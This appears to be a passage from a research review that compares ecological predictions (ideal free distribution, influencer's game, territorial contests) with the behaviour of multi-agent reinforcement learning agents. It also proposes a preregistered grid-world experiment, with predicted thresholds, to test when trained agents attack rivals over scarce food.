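The best-developed comparison concerns the ideal free distribution, the prediction that animals free to go anywhere will spread out in proportion to the food, so that none could do better by moving. Choi and Ahn (2024) tested it in *Evolutionary Dispersal of Ecological Species via Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with 1,500 agents on a 40-by-40 grid. One patch held 1,000 units of food and another held 500, so the theory predicts twice as many agents in the richer patch. After training, the richer patch had 2.08 times as many on average, so each agent there had about 4 per cent less food than an agent in the poorer patch.

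That is a close match, but the researchers had built much of the prediction into the reward. Each agent's reward was the amount of food in its cell divided by the number of competitors there, and eating did not use up the food. The result shows that agents can learn to equalise this quantity, but not that agents rewarded only for what they eat would spread out in the same way.

Agents may not need to learn to behave as these models predict. *A learner-free swarm approximates the explore-exploit equilibrium allocation* (2026) describes a swarm that comes close to the ideal free distribution by following a fixed rule, with no reward or training. The paper also cites work by Wispinski and colleagues (2023), in which trained agents left a patch of food at close to the best time as it ran out. The prediction of when to leave concerns a single forager without rivals.

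Lovett and Fu (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes*, come closer to the kind of threshold that a forecast of attacks would need. Their players choose positions along a line of resources, and each gets a larger share of the resources near its own position. The theory predicts that players with a wide enough reach all gather at the average position of the resources. They separate once their reach falls below

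√((N − 2)/(N − 1)) × the standard deviation of the resources

where N is the number of players. For three players, the threshold is 0.71 standard deviations. For two it is zero, so they should never separate. As reach shrinks further, three players should first take up separate positions, then chase each other in a cycle, and finally form a pair and a lone player. Independent Q-learners with limited information went through the same sequence. This is encouraging evidence that a theory can predict how learners' behaviour will change as conditions change.

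In all these studies, agents compete only by using or sharing a resource, and none can remove another. The evidence for territory formation is weaker. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* reports that one agent had to be given an advantage before it had a chance to exclude the others. The simulation by Bouteiller and colleagues directly tests a contest rule, but its agents choose between "hawk" and "dove" and never have to learn how to fight. Ecological theory has therefore best predicted the behaviour of trained agents in exploitation competition, while its predictions about attacks have been tested much less.

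### An experiment that could count against the ecological model

A stronger test would start with two agents in a version of Gathering where eating an apple takes five steps, so that each can collect at most 0.2 per step. The experimenter would vary five conditions independently:

- The flow of apples is 0.08, 0.18, 0.26, 0.32 or 0.40 per step.
- The apples are in a room with one entrance or on open ground.
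- Each attack costs the attacker nothing or 0.5 apples.
- A successful attack removes the rival for 5, 25 or 100 steps.
- Both agents have a working beam, or only one does.

This makes 120 environments. The researchers would first train separate agents with a direct reward for hitting a rival. On each map, they would measure how many steps an attack takes, how often it succeeds and how many apples the attacker forgoes. They would then put these measurements into the attack condition and publish the predicted thresholds before starting the main training runs. If an attack takes five steps and succeeds half the time, the predictions for open ground are as follows.

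| Removal time (steps) | Attack costs nothing | Attack costs 0.5 apples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No attacks | No attacks |
| 25 | Attacks below 0.286 apples per step | Attacks between 0.133 and 0.229 |
| 100 | Attacks below 0.364 | Attacks between 0.022 and 0.345 |

These limits ignore discounting, but a discount factor of 0.999 would change them by at most about 0.004. At the five chosen flows, the model predicts attacks in 12 of the 30 combinations of flow, cost and removal time, and none in the other 18. If a room with a single entrance cut the time for an attack from five steps to two, the limit for attacks that have no cost and a 25-step removal would rise from 0.286 to 0.345. The model would then predict attacks at a flow of 0.32 in the room but not on open ground.

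Half of the runs should start with untrained agents and half with agents that already know how to shoot. If only the experienced agents attack when the ecological model predicts that attacking would benefit them, the model is right about the incentives, but the untrained agents have failed to discover the attack. A control group with a beam that does nothing would show how much firing comes from exploration alone.

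The researchers should repeat the whole experiment with three network sizes and remeasure the speed and accuracy of attacks for each. A larger network may move the thresholds, but only as far as the new measurements predict. With ten runs per condition, the full design needs 7,200 runs, or 288 billion steps if each run is as long as those in Gathering. A first version with one network size and two working beams would need 1,200 runs.

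The clearest evidence against the model could come from runs in which only one agent has a beam, so its rival cannot retaliate. Under the model, if that agent already knows how to shoot, loses 0.5 apples per attack and removes its rival for 25 steps, it should attack at a flow of 0.18 but not at 0.08 or 0.26. If most runs showed more attacks per encounter at 0.08 than at 0.18, even after long training, the model would be wrong about how scarcity affects attacks. If runs with the same settings split between steady attack and steady peace, no single threshold could predict what a new run would do, although a game-theoretic model with two stable outcomes might still fit.
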